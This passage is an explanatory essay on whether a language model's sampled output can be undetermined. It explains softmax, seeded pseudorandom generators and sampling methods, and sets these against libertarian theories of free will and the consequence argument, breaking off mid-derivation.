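# Pseudorandom, floating-point and quantum randomness as sources of indeterminism in AI

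## What does it mean for a computer's output to be undetermined?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly computing how probable each possible next word is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models and often give different answers to the same request. Someone who types "Pick a pet for me: cat, dog or fish. One word." might get "cat", then open a new conversation, type the same thing and get "dog". Some people take this variation as a sign that nothing settled the answer beforehand. If they are right, it matters to an old dispute about free will, in which one side holds that nobody acts freely unless the past leaves some of the future open.

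The two answers may differ because the circumstances of the two requests differed in some way the user could not see, or because the same circumstances can lead to either answer. The user can't tell which from the answers alone. Finding out requires tracing the steps the computer takes from the prompt to the word.

### From prompt to text

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

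$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, which the user or operator sets. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1.

Suppose that only three tokens matter, with logits of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "fish". At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering the temperature sharpens the contrast between them, so the probability of "cat" rises to 0.87 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.51 at a temperature of 2. The formula would divide by zero at a temperature of zero, so programs treat that setting as a special case and always take the most probable token. This is called greedy decoding, and it uses no random numbers.

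At any higher temperature, a part of the system called the sampler picks the token. A simple sampler lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, so that "cat" covers the stretch up to 0.67, "dog" the stretch from there to 0.91, and "fish" the rest. It then takes in a number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose stretch contains that number, so 0.40 gives "cat" and 0.75 gives "dog". The chosen token joins the text, the network computes fresh logits for the longer text, and the loop repeats until the answer is complete. Because each token becomes part of the input for the next step, one different pick near the start can change the rest of a long answer.

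In the pet example, a single number could account for the whole difference between the two replies. The softmax formula doesn't specify where that number comes from. The probability of "dog" can be 0.24 whether a procedure had already fixed the number that morning or a natural process produced it at that moment.

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, distinguishes an idealized and a literal interpretation of the sampling step. The idealized interpretation treats the token as a random variable with the probabilities that the network computed, and leaves out how the sampler works. On the literal interpretation, the model runs on a deterministic machine, and its sampler uses numbers that only appear random. Beckers prefers the idealized interpretation because he wants to work out what a model might have answered to a different prompt. But an account of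 whether the answer was undetermined has to include the sampler, because any indeterminism would have to come from there.

### Determinism and indeterminism

Determinism is the thesis that the complete past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. Indeterminism is the thesis that, at least once, they allow more than one. In *The Powers of Rational Beings*, the philosopher Peter van Inwagen (2009) illustrates the difference with a road. If indeterminism is true, the road forks in places, and a traveller could take either branch without breaking any law of nature. If determinism is true, the road never forks. Other stretches of road lie close beside it and look like branches from a distance, but they do not connect to it, and the traveller would need a miracle to reach them.

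*Arguments for Incompatibilism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a stricter definition. Determinism holds if a complete description of the world at any time, together with a complete statement of the laws, entails every truth about later times. In terms of possible worlds, this means that any world that has our laws and matches ours exactly at one moment also matches it at every later moment.

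The word "complete" matters here because a partial description can leave out something that affects the outcome. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, Mary notices a bright blue star and decides to stay outside a little longer. The state of the solar system a month earlier did not fix her decision, because the starlight had not yet arrived. The description covered too small a region, so the example is not evidence of indeterminism. Similarly, a description of a server alone leaves out requests that are yet to reach it from around the world.

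Determinism is a thesis about the whole world, but the question about the chatbot concerns one output. Here, an output is undetermined, relative to some earlier moment, if the complete state of the world at that moment and the laws of nature together leave at least one other output possible.

For a chatbot's answer to be undetermined, a chance event has to make a difference to that answer. Indeterminism somewhere in the universe is not enough. The same encyclopedia entry imagines a world that runs on strict laws, except that once every thousand years, within a region a thousand light years in radius, a particle pops into existence without a cause. Determinism is false in that world, but nearly everything that happens there is still fixed.

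Whether an output is determined also depends on which earlier moment we consider. Suppose a chance event at noon supplies the number that a sampler uses at one o'clock. The output is undetermined relative to the morning, but it may be entirely fixed relative to half past twelve, because the number is already in memory. We can use "the whole computation" to mean the program together with everything it reads, including any stored numbers that drive the sampler. A whole computation can be deterministic from one step to the next and still contain something that the more distant past did not fix.

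Van Inwagen illustrates the definition by imagining that a supernatural agency rolls history back to noon on 11 March 1893 and lets it run forward again, many times over. If determinism is true, the same wars and assassinations follow every time, so any difference between runs would mean that determinism is false.

To apply the test to the chatbot, one would have to restore the entire world to the instant when the user first pressed the key, including the server's memory, its clock, and the requests other people were sending. If a rerun ever produced "dog" instead of "cat", the answer was undetermined. Nobody can carry out this test, and typing the prompt again is a much weaker one because the second request arrives in a later and different world. Whether the answer was undetermined therefore depends on how the machinery works and on the laws of physics, and counting different replies cannot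 settle it.

### Unpredictable, varying and undetermined

People who see the two replies tend to confuse three claims: that nobody could have predicted the answer, that it varies from run to run, and that the past and the laws of nature left it open. Either of the first two can be true even if the third is false.

A deterministic system can be unpredictable in practice. *Causal Determinism* describes an idealised, frictionless billiard table with a convex obstacle on it. The table is deterministic by construction, since Newton's laws fix the ball's entire path from its starting position and direction. Bounces off the straight cushions do little to widen a small difference between two starting directions, but every bounce off the curved obstacle amplifies it. After several such bounces, two balls that started almost together are on very different paths, so an observer with any ordinary measuring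 instrument soon can't predict where the ball will go.

Complicated machinery can have the same effect without any such sensitivity. In *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon*, the physicist Mark Hadley imagines a fairground automaton that pours a cup of tea and then either drinks it or leaves it, depending on the position of some cogs in a closed box. By his count, ten cogs with ten gear ratios each give the box ten billion internal states. Spectators cannot tell what the machine will do next, but only because they cannot see the cogs, and an engineer who opened the box could predict it.

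An output can also be predictable without being determined. Suppose that a sampler drew on genuine chance and that the network gave one token a probability of 0.999. Anyone who predicted that token would almost always be right, but the output would still be undetermined.

Variation between runs is just as weak a guide to whether an output is undetermined. Suppose a program reads the clock and prints "heads" if the number of seconds is even and "tails" if it is odd. The same code can print "heads" on one run and "tails" a second later. But rolling back history to the first run would also restore the clock, and the program would print "heads" again. Hadley gives his automaton a similar clock, which counts nanoseconds and sets the lever according to whether the count is odd or even when the coin drops. No spectator could control or foresee the result, but he points out that identical copies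 of the machine would act identically if their coins dropped at the same nanosecond.

How random a process looks also depends on how closely one observes it. If an observer divides the billiard table into quarters and notes every thirty seconds which quarter the ball is in, the record looks highly random. With two-centimetre squares and ten readings a second, it does not. The philosopher Patrick Suppes concluded from mathematical results in this area that, for some processes, observers cannot decide between a deterministic description and a chancy one, however many observations they make. John Winnie disputed this, and the billiard table shows why one might, since finer observation reveals its determinism. A chatbot user is like the coarse observer, because the user sees the words but none of the numbers used to produce them.

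### What computer scientists mean by "nondeterministic"

Engineers routinely call language models nondeterministic, which adds to the confusion because the word means something different in computing. *Modeling Time in Computing* (2008), a survey of how computer scientists represent time, formally defines a system as nondeterministic if it can move from the same present state, with the same input, to different future states by making arbitrary "choices". The survey's example is an arbiter, a component that receives two requests at the same instant and grants one of them first.

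Although this sounds very close to the philosopher's definition, "state" here means only what the model of the system describes, which is far less than the state of the world. The model does not specify which request goes first. Any actual arbiter will settle the order somehow, perhaps through a tiny difference in voltage that the model leaves out.

The computer scientist Stephen Edwards, in *On Determinism*, makes this dependence on the description explicit. He divides whatever can affect a running program into the inputs that a model of computation accounts for, $i$, and everything else in the environment, $e$. With $s$ for the program and $c$ for the choices that engineers make in implementing it, the model is deterministic if

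$$p(s, c)(i, e) = (d(s, i),\, b)$$

The left side is the system as built and run. On the right side, $d(s,i)$ is the output and $b$ is any other behaviour, such as running time or power consumption. The output depends only on $s$ and $i$, so neither the environment nor the engineers' choices can alter it. Edwards applies this to C programs that read the current time. The same program on the same machine counts as deterministic only if the list of inputs includes the time and fine details of how fast the program runs.

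The same ambiguity arises with language models. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, a server is deterministic in the sense that it will give exactly the same outputs if it receives exactly the same set of requests from all its users. It is nondeterministic for any single user, because other people's requests affect the result and that user does not count them as input.

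In computing, "nondeterministic" usually means that the inputs someone has listed do not fix the output. An output is undetermined in the philosopher's sense, relative to some earlier moment, if even the complete state of the world at that moment does not fix it. No shorter list of facts about that moment would fix it either. But an output that a shorter list leaves open may still be fixed by the complete state, and most of what engineers call nondeterminism would disappear if they wrote a longer list.

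Lee (2021), in *Determinism*, argues that determinism is a property of models and never of physical systems, because it depends on how someone has defined the inputs and the behaviour. This seems right as an account of engineering practice, but it does not settle the philosophical question, which concerns the complete description combined with whatever the true laws are.

*The Epistemology of Nondeterminism* (Bjorndahl, 2018) instead ties nondeterminism to what an observer could find out. A user may be equally ignorant of what a random number generator will produce and what a database lookup will return, but the user could have checked the database first. On this account, a process is deterministic if some measurement beforehand could reveal everything that one could learn afterwards, and nondeterministic otherwise. Which measurements are feasible depends on the available tools, so a process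 can be nondeterministic for one observer and deterministic for another with better instruments.

This explains well why a random number generator seems different from a lookup. Bjorndahl adds that any nondeterministic process might count as deterministic given powerful enough tools. A believer in real chance would object that if the past leaves an outcome open, even a perfect instrument has nothing to detect beforehand. Bjorndahl's formal models rule that case out from the start, because in them the present state always fixes the result of running a program.

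### Where openness might come from

Three features of real systems could make a model's answers vary. Most samplers get their numbers from a pseudorandom number generator, a deterministic procedure that stretches a short starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Answers can also vary with the sampler switched off, because computers round the results of their sums, and how a server batches requests can change the rounding enough to alter which token scores highest. Finally, a system can take its numbers from a hardware random number generator, which measures physical noise. In a quantum random number generator, that noise comes from a quantum measurement. Many physicists regard the result of such a measurement as pure chance, though *Causal Determinism* also describes deterministic interpretations of quantum mechanics.

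The origin of these numbers matters beyond engineering because of libertarianism, the view that people have free will and that free will requires indeterminism. (The political doctrine of the same name is unrelated.) Van Inwagen explains the intuition behind this view. Having free will means that, at least sometimes, more than one future is open to the person deciding. If determinism is true, only the actual future is physically possible, and a physically impossible future does not seem open to anyone.

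Compatibilists, among them Thomas Hobbes, David Hume and John Stuart Mill, deny that free will and determinism conflict. On one simple compatibilist view, which van Inwagen describes in order to criticise it, a future is open to someone if it would happen if they chose it, even if the past makes that choice impossible. Someone who accepts this view has little reason to care whether a sampler gets its numbers from a formula or from a decaying atom.

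The difference is essential for a libertarian about free will, because a system would fail the first requirement if the distant past had fixed its every output. Meeting that requirement would not be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* explains that philosophers who think freedom needs indeterminism disagree about which kind it needs and where in the process leading to an action it has to occur.

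## What kind of indeterminism do libertarians about free will require?

The best-known argument that determinism would rule out free will is the consequence argument, which van Inwagen set out in 1983. *So Far Incompatibilism and the Consequence Argument* (2006) quotes his informal version. If determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and events in the remote past. What happened before we were born is not up to us, and neither are the laws. So their consequences, including what we do now, are not up to us.

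### The consequence argument step by step

The formal version writes $Np$ to mean that $p$ is true and that nobody has, or ever had, any choice about it. Let $P_0$ be a complete description of the world at some moment before there were any people, $L$ the laws of nature, and $p$ the statement that a woman named Ann went to the beach last weekend. If determinism is true, $P_0$ and $L$ together entail $p$, and nobody has a choice about what entails what. The argument, whose final steps *How to Make Beta Better* lays out, then runs:

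1. $N(P_0 \rightarrow (L \rightarrow p))$, from determinism
2. $N P_0$, because nobody has a choice about the remote past
3. $N(L \rightarrow p)$, from lines 1 and 2
4. $N L$, because nobody has a choice about the laws
5. $N p$, from lines 3 and 4

Lines 3 and 5 rely on a rule called beta. If nobody has a choice about $p$, and nobody has a choice about whether $q$ is true if $p$ is, then nobody has a choice about $q$.

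Much of the dispute has been about beta. The philosophers Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample that uses a coin nobody tosses. The coin does not land heads, and nobody could have made it land heads, because a toss could have come up tails. The same goes for tails. Beta then implies that nobody had a choice about whether the coin landed on either side, which is false, since anyone nearby could have tossed it.

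The usual repair changes the meaning of $N$, so that nobody has a choice about $p$ only if nobody could do anything after which $p$ *might* be false. A person who tossed the coin might have got heads, so the counterexample no longer works. According to *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism*, this repair makes the argument valid but strengthens both premises, when strengthening just one would be enough for validity.

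Compatibilists can still reject a premise. *van Inwagen on Free Will* contends that the argument depends on a highly controversial premise, and that the evidence for this premise supports weaker ones that a compatibilist could accept just as well. The paper concludes that the argument is not decisive, without claiming that it is plainly unsound.

Other libertarians start from what it takes to deserve blame. *A Libertarian Response to Dennett and Harris on Free Will* (Lemos, 2017) takes an example from the philosopher Bruce Waller. Ann and Barbara can each enjoy a weekend at the beach or keep a promise to help a friend move. Ann thinks briefly and goes to the beach, while Barbara thinks for longer and keeps her promise. If determinism is true, factors beyond Ann's control made her someone who would stop thinking too soon. Waller concludes that nobody deserves blame, whereas Lemos concludes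 that deserving it requires some undetermined acts, through which people become ultimately responsible for their own characters.

Libertarians agree that free will requires more than adding chance to a deterministic world. Kane (2009) writes in *Free Will and the Dialectic of Selfhood* that "chance after all is not freedom". On Balaguer's (2023) definition in *Libertarianism*, a person has libertarian freedom only if some of her decisions are both undetermined and "appropriately non-random", which means roughly that she is the one who makes them. The indeterminism must also help to make them hers. Libertarians disagree about how it could do that, and their views fall into three groups.

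### Kane's self-forming actions

Event-causal libertarians hold that ordinary events, such as a person's recognising a reason, cause free decisions without making them inevitable. On this view, an undetermined decision still has causes, which give it some probability of happening.

Robert Kane's version begins with what he calls ultimate responsibility, which requires a person to be at least partly responsible for anything that was a sufficient cause or motive for their action. If a man's cruel character made his crime inevitable, he is ultimately responsible for it only if something he did earlier helped to form that character. The same condition applies to the earlier act, and the series would go back forever unless some acts had no sufficient cause or motive. Kane calls these self-forming actions. A later act that a person's settled character makes inevitable can still be free, as long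 as self-forming actions helped to form that character.

Kane thinks these undetermined choices happen when people are torn. In his example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley, and she wants both to stop and call for help and to get to her meeting. Kane suggests that a conflict like this moves parts of the brain away from thermodynamic equilibrium and makes them sensitive to undetermined events at the level of neurons. He pictures two linked neural networks, one fed by her moral reasons and the other by her ambitions. Each produces noise that hinders the other, and she chooses when one reaches a threshold.

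Kane argues that noise need not take away the businesswoman's control over her choice. He compares her to a husband who swings his arm at his wife's glass table, intending to break it. Undetermined events in the husband's nerves leave it open whether the glass will break. If it does, "chance did it, not me" is a poor excuse, because he succeeded in what he was trying to do. The businesswoman, unlike him, is trying to do two things at once, so whichever choice she makes, she will have succeeded at one of them, for reasons she endorses. Kane also holds that the indeterminism is a property of her effort itself, which lasts until she chooses, so she does not first make an effort and then wait for chance to settle the matter.

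The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions parts of Kane's account. People often try to make up their minds, but it is unclear what trying to make one particular choice would be, and trying to make two incompatible choices at once seems irrational. The comparison with the husband who breaks the table raises a deeper difficulty. He broke it freely only because he freely tried to, so the businesswoman's efforts would also have to be free. Kane traces their freedom to her earlier free choices, but this doesn't explain how the first such efforts in anyone's life could be free.

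### Balaguer's torn decisions

Mark Balaguer's theory does not require the double effort. He defines a torn decision as one in which a person has reasons for several options, feels torn about which is best, and decides without resolving the conflict. He thinks people make such decisions several times a day, for instance between eggs and cereal, and occasionally about something as important as whether to take a good job in a city they dislike. A decision is not torn if the person leans towards one option when choosing, or if the options are so alike that nobody would feel torn.

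In *determinism and its relevance to the free will question*, Balaguer argues that if a torn decision is undetermined in the right way at the moment of choice, it is also free in the libertarian sense. He takes decisions to be events in the brain, so this freedom requires nothing beyond ordinary events. Whether any torn decisions are undetermined in this way is a scientific question, and according to a review of his book *Free Will as an Open Scientific Problem* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks we currently have no good reason to answer yes or no. He gives no weight to our sense of being free, because he thinks intuition can tell us no more about subatomic physics than about how many planets orbit Alpha Centauri.

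### Indeterminism before the decision

Kane and Balaguer both put the indeterminism at the moment of choice. The philosopher Alfred Mele worked out a view on which it can come earlier. While a woman deliberates, it may be undetermined which of her beliefs come to mind. The beliefs that do help produce her judgement about what is best, and that judgement may then determine her decision. Mele argues that she loses little or no control this way, because the view concerns only beliefs whose coming to mind she would not control in a deterministic world either. The benefit is that conditions wholly outside her were not sufficient, at any time before the decision, to produce it.

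Laura Ekstrom also defends indeterministic causation among events, and she accepts talk of agents as causes only if it reduces to talk of events. Her earlier account located the indeterminism in how people form preferences. A preference, in her sense, is a desire that a person forms by critically evaluating it in light of their conception of the good. The evaluation does not determine which preference the person will form, but the preference can then determine what they decide and do. Ekstrom has since criticised this account and now places the indeterminism in the production of free actions themselves.

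The consequence argument poses a problem for both of the earlier placements. Suppose it is not up to a woman which beliefs come to mind, and not up to her that those beliefs lead to the decision she makes. By a principle much like beta, the decision is not up to her either. Someone who rejects the principle to save Mele's account gives up a main reason for wanting indeterminism. Kane, quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Free Will Questions* (2018), similarly objects that a person on such a view merely reacts to chance events after they happen, while free will would require her to control which of them happen.

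### Agents as causes, and actions without causes

Agent-causal libertarians think that earlier events must leave a free decision undetermined, but that no chain of events, however much chance it contains, amounts to a person settling what she does. They regard a person as a substance, meaning a thing that persists through changes, and hold that she causes her free decisions directly, in a sense that can't be reduced to her beliefs and desires causing them.

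Timothy O'Connor holds that to decide freely is to cause oneself to have an intention. On his account, a desire the agent already had explains her decision if she believed the act would help satisfy it and her intention is to act in order to satisfy it. The desire need not cause anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that other explanations do not work this way. If lightning starts a brush fire, the dryness of the brush helps explain why the lightning started the fire only because the dryness had a causal effect.

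In Randolph Clarke's version of the agent-causal view, reasons do cause decisions. If Leo is deliberating about whether to tell the truth or lie, recognising the reasons for each option gives him some chance of choosing it, but he will make either decision only if he himself also causes it. On this account, reasons have an ordinary causal role and Leo is still the origin of his decision, although philosophers dispute whether the two kinds of causation are compatible.

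It is also unclear whether agent causation would be special to people. Some of its recent defenders hold that substances do all the causing in nature, which makes agent causation less mysterious. But then an electron might also settle what it does without being determined to. If so, Leo may differ from the electron in acting for a purpose, and his being an undetermined source of his actions matters less than it seemed to.

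Carl Ginet belongs to the third family, which holds that a free action need not have a cause. He argues that if earlier events caused an action, even indeterministically, chance would determine whether it happened, and it would not be up to the agent. On his view, what makes something an action is that the agent experiences it *as if* she were directly making it happen.

Which reasons an agent acts on depends on her intentions. In an example adapted from Ginet, a woman enters a room where her friend is asleep. She wants to get her glasses from the room, and she also wants to wake him for company. She acts on the first desire if, as she goes in, she remembers it and intends her entering to help satisfy it. She does not act on the second unless she also intends her entering to help satisfy that one.

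Ginet concedes that direct brain stimulation could produce an event with the same inner feel in a person who had no relevant desire or intention. The person hardly seems to be exercising control in that case, so the feel alone does not seem to be enough for control. Many everyday actions also appear to have causes. If a man buys a chocolate cake because his wife asked for one, and would have bought a carrot cake had she asked for that, her request looks like a cause of his action. A theory that allowed only uncaused actions to be free would leave very few free actions.

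### Five requirements

These theories disagree about a great deal, but they yield five requirements against which one can test a source of randomness:

1. **Openness:** the complete past and the laws of nature leave more than one outcome possible.
2. **Timing:** the outcome is still open at the right stage.
3. **Location:** the openness lies inside the agent's decision process.
4. **Relevance:** the openness affects what the agent decides, beyond how she carries the decision out.
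5. **Control:** the agent controls which outcome occurs.

All three families require openness, though Kane requires it only of self-forming actions. Unpredictability is not enough for openness, as the frictionless billiard table showed. *Free will is compatible with randomness* (Calude, Kroon and Poznanovic, 2016) makes the same point about coin tosses and software-generated numbers, which can lack any discernible pattern even when the process that produces them is deterministic.

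The consequence argument shows why a lack of pattern does not make an outcome open. None of its premises is about what anyone knows or can predict, so it applies to a deterministic process that no one can predict just as it applies to a clock. The chooser's ignorance does not make the outcome open either. Calude and his co-authors point out that someone in a deterministic universe might have only one option available and presumably be unaware of it.

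The cognitive scientist MacKay tried to find freedom in unpredictability. Suppose a scientist tells a woman that she will order tea. She can order coffee instead, and she can also defy any revised prediction that accounts for her defiance. MacKay concluded that what she orders is up to her even if the world is deterministic. In *Libertarian free will and quantum indeterminism*, the physicists Mandayam Nayakar, Omkar and Srikanth (2012) reply that he equates free will with unpredictability, which is different from real freedom and even from indeterminism. Hearing the prediction changes the woman's brain, so the prediction no longer fits it. If the scientist kept the predictions secret, they could be right every time without contradicting MacKay's argument.

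The theories differ most over timing. Kane's account of self-forming actions and Balaguer's account of torn decisions require the outcome to stay open until the person chooses. O'Connor and Clarke likewise require that nothing earlier determine what the agent causes. Mele, and Ekstrom in her earlier work, allow the last open moment to come during deliberation. On all of these views, a chance event before the person was born comes too early. After that event, conditions outside her could determine everything she did, and one could repeat the consequence argument, starting just after the event.

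Where the indeterminism occurs also matters. Balaguer imagines that Martians control all of someone's decisions by remote control, and that some chance enters the signal on the way. Her decisions are undetermined, but she doesn't make them. Kane avoids this problem by having the noise come from the agent's own conflicting desires, and Mele by having it affect which of her own beliefs she considers. Agent-causal theorists would not accept noise from any part of the agent as a substitute for the agent herself causing the action. Ginet would object to any chance event that caused the action, wherever it occurred.

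Indeterminism is relevant when it affects what an agent decides, not just whether the agent succeeds in carrying out the decision. Kane describes an assassin whose arm may jerk because of undetermined events in his nervous system. Chance affects whether he hits the prime minister, but he has already decided to shoot. Kane holds him responsible if he succeeds, but does not count the shooting as self-forming, because the assassin is not torn about what to do.

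Chance can also occur within decision-making and make almost no difference to it. Balaguer imagines a person whose desires always give her choices a probability of at least 0.9999999. Her choices are strictly undetermined, but they are her own because they follow her desires so closely, and the tiny remaining chance contributes nothing to making them hers. Balaguer denies that this is libertarian freedom, so a very small probability of an alternative satisfies the openness requirement but not the relevance requirement.

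Libertarians also all require control, but disagree about what it is. Calude and his co-authors note that a person can intentionally flip a coin but cannot intentionally get heads, so she lacks the control to choose heads freely. Kane requires "plural voluntary control", the ability to bring about whichever option one wills, on purpose and for one's reasons, without coercion. He admits that indeterminism reduces the businesswoman's control over each of the two things she is trying to do, but replies that the obstacle comes from her own will. Balaguer thinks that when a torn decision is undetermined in the right way, the agent is already its author. O'Connor and Clarke think control requires the agent herself to be a cause, while Ginet thinks it requires no causation at all.

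Mandayam Nayakar and his co-authors doubt that ordinary physical chance allows for control. If a fixed probability rule governs a long series of choices, the average result approaches the value given by the rule. A free agent who really influenced the results would move the average away from that value, so they conclude that free will must come from outside physics. They assume that control has to affect the statistics. But Clarke's Leo can cause whichever decision occurs without changing the probability that his reasons gave each one. Critics would answer that whether he lies or tells the truth is then a matter of luck.

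Whether a source of variation in a language model's output meets these requirements depends on how the source works. The control requirement also depends on whether the model is the kind of thing that could control anything. The requirements alone therefore don't settle any cell in the table.

| Source of variation | Openness | Timing | Location | Relevance | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded pseudorandom sampling | | | | | |
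| Rounding differences that depend on the batch | | | | | |
| Hardware random number generator | | | | | |
| Quantum random number generator | | | | | |

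## Is a language model that samples from a seed deterministic?

A language model that samples from a seed is deterministic if the seed counts as one of its inputs. If nothing else varies, the same model, prompt, settings and seed will always give the same text. A pseudorandom number generator small enough to work through by hand shows how this happens.

### A toy generator

The toy generator stores a single whole number from 0 to 15, called its state. To produce a new number, it multiplies the state by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16:

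$$x' = (5x + 3) \bmod 16$$

Here $x$ is the old state and $x'$ is the new one. Dividing $x'$ by 16 gives a number $u$ that is at least 0 and less than 1, as the sampler requires.

Suppose someone asks a model to pick a drink, and the network computes probabilities of 0.5 for "tea", 0.3 for "coffee" and 0.2 for "water". On the line from 0 to 1, "tea" covers the interval from 0 to 0.5, "coffee" from 0.5 to 0.8, and "water" from 0.8 to 1. A number on a boundary belongs to the interval above it.

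With a seed of 7, the generator computes 5 × 7 + 3 = 38, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 16. Then $u$ is 6/16 = 0.375, and the sampler picks "tea". With a seed of 8, it computes 43, which leaves 11, so $u$ is 0.6875 and the sampler picks "coffee". Running either seed again repeats the same arithmetic and gives the same word. A user who can't see the seeds sees only that the answer changes.

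For a longer text, the generator continues from its latest state. Starting from 7, it produces 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4 and 7, then repeats. Seed 8 starts at a different point in the same cycle. If the sampler picked a drink at each of the 16 steps, with the same probabilities every time, it would pick "tea" eight times, "coffee" five times and "water" three times. Those shares (50%, 31% and 19%) are very close to the network's probabilities, but because the seed determines every pick, the match is not evidence of chance.

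The toy generator is obviously flawed because its states alternate between odd and even. Real generators have far longer cycles, and their patterns are much harder to see.

### The generators in real systems

PyTorch and JAX are software frameworks for building and running neural networks. The documentation for PyTorch's *Generator* says that on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models, random numbers come from a generator called Philox4x32-10. A JAX design note describes JAX's default generator, which is based on a function called Threefry.

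Philox and Threefry are counter-based generators, which scramble together a key that comes from the seed and a counter that goes up by one each time. The toy generator instead feeds each result back in to get the next one. According to slides from Florida State University, Philox multiplies numbers and combines their bits for seven to ten rounds, while Threefry uses additions, shifts and bit combinations for 12 to 20 rounds.

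This design suits GPUs, which run thousands of small tasks at once, because a program can compute the thousandth number without computing the 999 before it. In PyTorch, each task normally draws from its own numbered subsequence, so the numbers it gets depend on the seed, the subsequence and the counter, not on the order in which the tasks finish.

On ordinary processors, PyTorch uses an older generator called the Mersenne Twister, whose state is 624 numbers of 32 bits each. A separate program written in Rust, ferrotorch, has its own version of this generator. According to its documentation, it reproduces ten of PyTorch's numbers byte for byte for seed 42. Someone who knows the formula and the seed can get the same "random" numbers without the original machine.

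PyTorch also lets a programmer save the generator's complete state and restore it later, so that the generator produces the same numbers again. This resembles van Inwagen's thought experiment of rolling back history, except that the programmer rolls back only the generator.

### Two ways to turn numbers into tokens

The drinks example uses a method called inverse transform sampling, which lays the tokens' stretches end to end in a fixed order. In symbols, the sampler picks the smallest $n$ for which

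$$p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n > u$$

The order of the tokens affects the answer, even if their probabilities stay the same. If "water" came first and "tea" last, "tea" would cover the range from 0.5 to 1, and seed 8 would give "tea" instead of "coffee".

The other standard method is the Gumbel-max rule. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) report in *DiFR* that most modern inference engines, the programs that run models on servers, use this rule because it is more efficient on GPUs. vLLM is one of these engines, while software from the company Hugging Face uses inverse transform sampling.

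The Gumbel-max rule needs a separate number $u_i$ for every token in the vocabulary. The program turns each one into a noise value, $g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$, and then picks the token with the highest noisy score:

$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i \,(\ell_i + T g_i)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $T$ is the temperature, and "arg max" means the token with the largest value of the expression. When $T = 0$, the noise disappears and the rule becomes greedy decoding.

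It isn't obvious that this gives each token its softmax probability. To see why it does, write $E_i$ for $-\ln u_i$. If $u_i$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, then $E_i$ behaves like the waiting time for a radioactive decay, with an average of 1. The noisy score becomes

$$\ell_i + T g_i = -T \ln\!\left(E_i\, e^{-\ell_i/T}\right)$$

The token with the highest score is therefore the one with the smallest value of $E_i\,e^{-\ell_i/T}$. This value is also a waiting time, but with rate $e^{\ell_i/T}$, so a token with a higher logit tends to have a shorter wait. When waiting times of this kind are independent, the probability that a given one is the shortest is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax formula.

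The toy generator can also supply the random numbers for this method. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the logits are the logarithms of the three probabilities, about −0.69 for "tea", −1.20 for "coffee" and −1.61 for "water". The first three numbers from seed 8 are 0.6875, 0.625 and 0.3125, which give noise values of about 0.98, 0.76 and −0.15. The noisy scores are then 0.29, −0.45 and −1.76, so the program picks "tea". With inverse transform sampling, seed 8 gave "coffee". The same seed and probabilities can therefore produce different words under different sampling methods, but each method produces the same word whenever it is rerun with the same seed.

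Many systems also remove unlikely tokens before they sample. A top-k filter keeps only the $k$ tokens with the highest logits. A top-p filter keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Both filters are fixed rules that use no random numbers.

### Why the seed fixes the whole answer

A proof by induction extends the point from one word to a text of any length. Let $w_n$ be the text after $n$ new tokens, and let $r_n$ be the state of the generator at that moment. Write $\theta$ for the network's weights, the numbers that training has set, and $\alpha$ for the settings, which include the temperature, any filters and the sampling method. Each step consists of three calculations:

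$$\ell_n = F_\theta(w_n), \qquad (u_n,\, r_{n+1}) = G(r_n), \qquad t_{n+1} = h_\alpha(\ell_n,\, u_n)$$

The network $F_\theta$ computes the logits from the text. The generator $G$ takes its current state and returns whatever numbers the sampler needs, along with its next state. The sampler $h_\alpha$ takes the logits and those numbers and returns a token, which the program adds to the text.

At the start, $w_0$ is the prompt, and the seed gives the generator's first state, $r_0$. So the weights, prompt, settings and seed fix the pair $(w_0, r_0)$. Now suppose that they fix the pair $(w_n, r_n)$ for some $n$. The three calculations then allow only one value for $t_{n+1}$ and one for $r_{n+1}$, so the same four things also fix $(w_{n+1}, r_{n+1})$. By induction, they fix the pair at every step. The program stops when it picks a special end token or reaches a length limit, and both of these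 depend only on the text and the settings. Therefore

$$\text{output} = f(\text{weights},\ \text{prompt},\ \text{settings},\ \text{seed})$$

The proof assumes that the network always computes exactly the same logits from the same text, although rounding differences can prevent this on a real server. It also assumes that each request starts with a freshly seeded generator. If many users' requests share one generator, earlier requests will have advanced it, so the formula must use the generator's state at the start of the request instead of the seed. If the model searches the web while answering, the pages it reads are also inputs.

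Once the seed and the other inputs are set, the formula allows only one answer, so the sampler cannot add any indeterminism. At an earlier moment, the answer could have been undetermined only if at least one of those inputs was. The formula doesn't establish whether the past determined the seed. A program might use a seed that an engineer typed in years ago, or take a new one from the clock or a hardware device.

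An undetermined seed may not make the model's output undetermined. In the toy example, seeds 6 and 7 both give "tea", so if chance decided between those two seeds, the one-word answer would still be determined.

### Why the sampler still looks random

Each sampling step seems random because the usual description of the model includes the text so far but not the generator's state. In the toy example, the next drink depends on which of 16 states the generator is in. Eight states lead to "tea", five to "coffee" and three to "water". Someone who doesn't know the state might treat all 16 as equally likely and so give "tea" a probability of 0.5.

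In general, the probability of a token $t$ given the text $w$ is an average over the possible generator states $r$:

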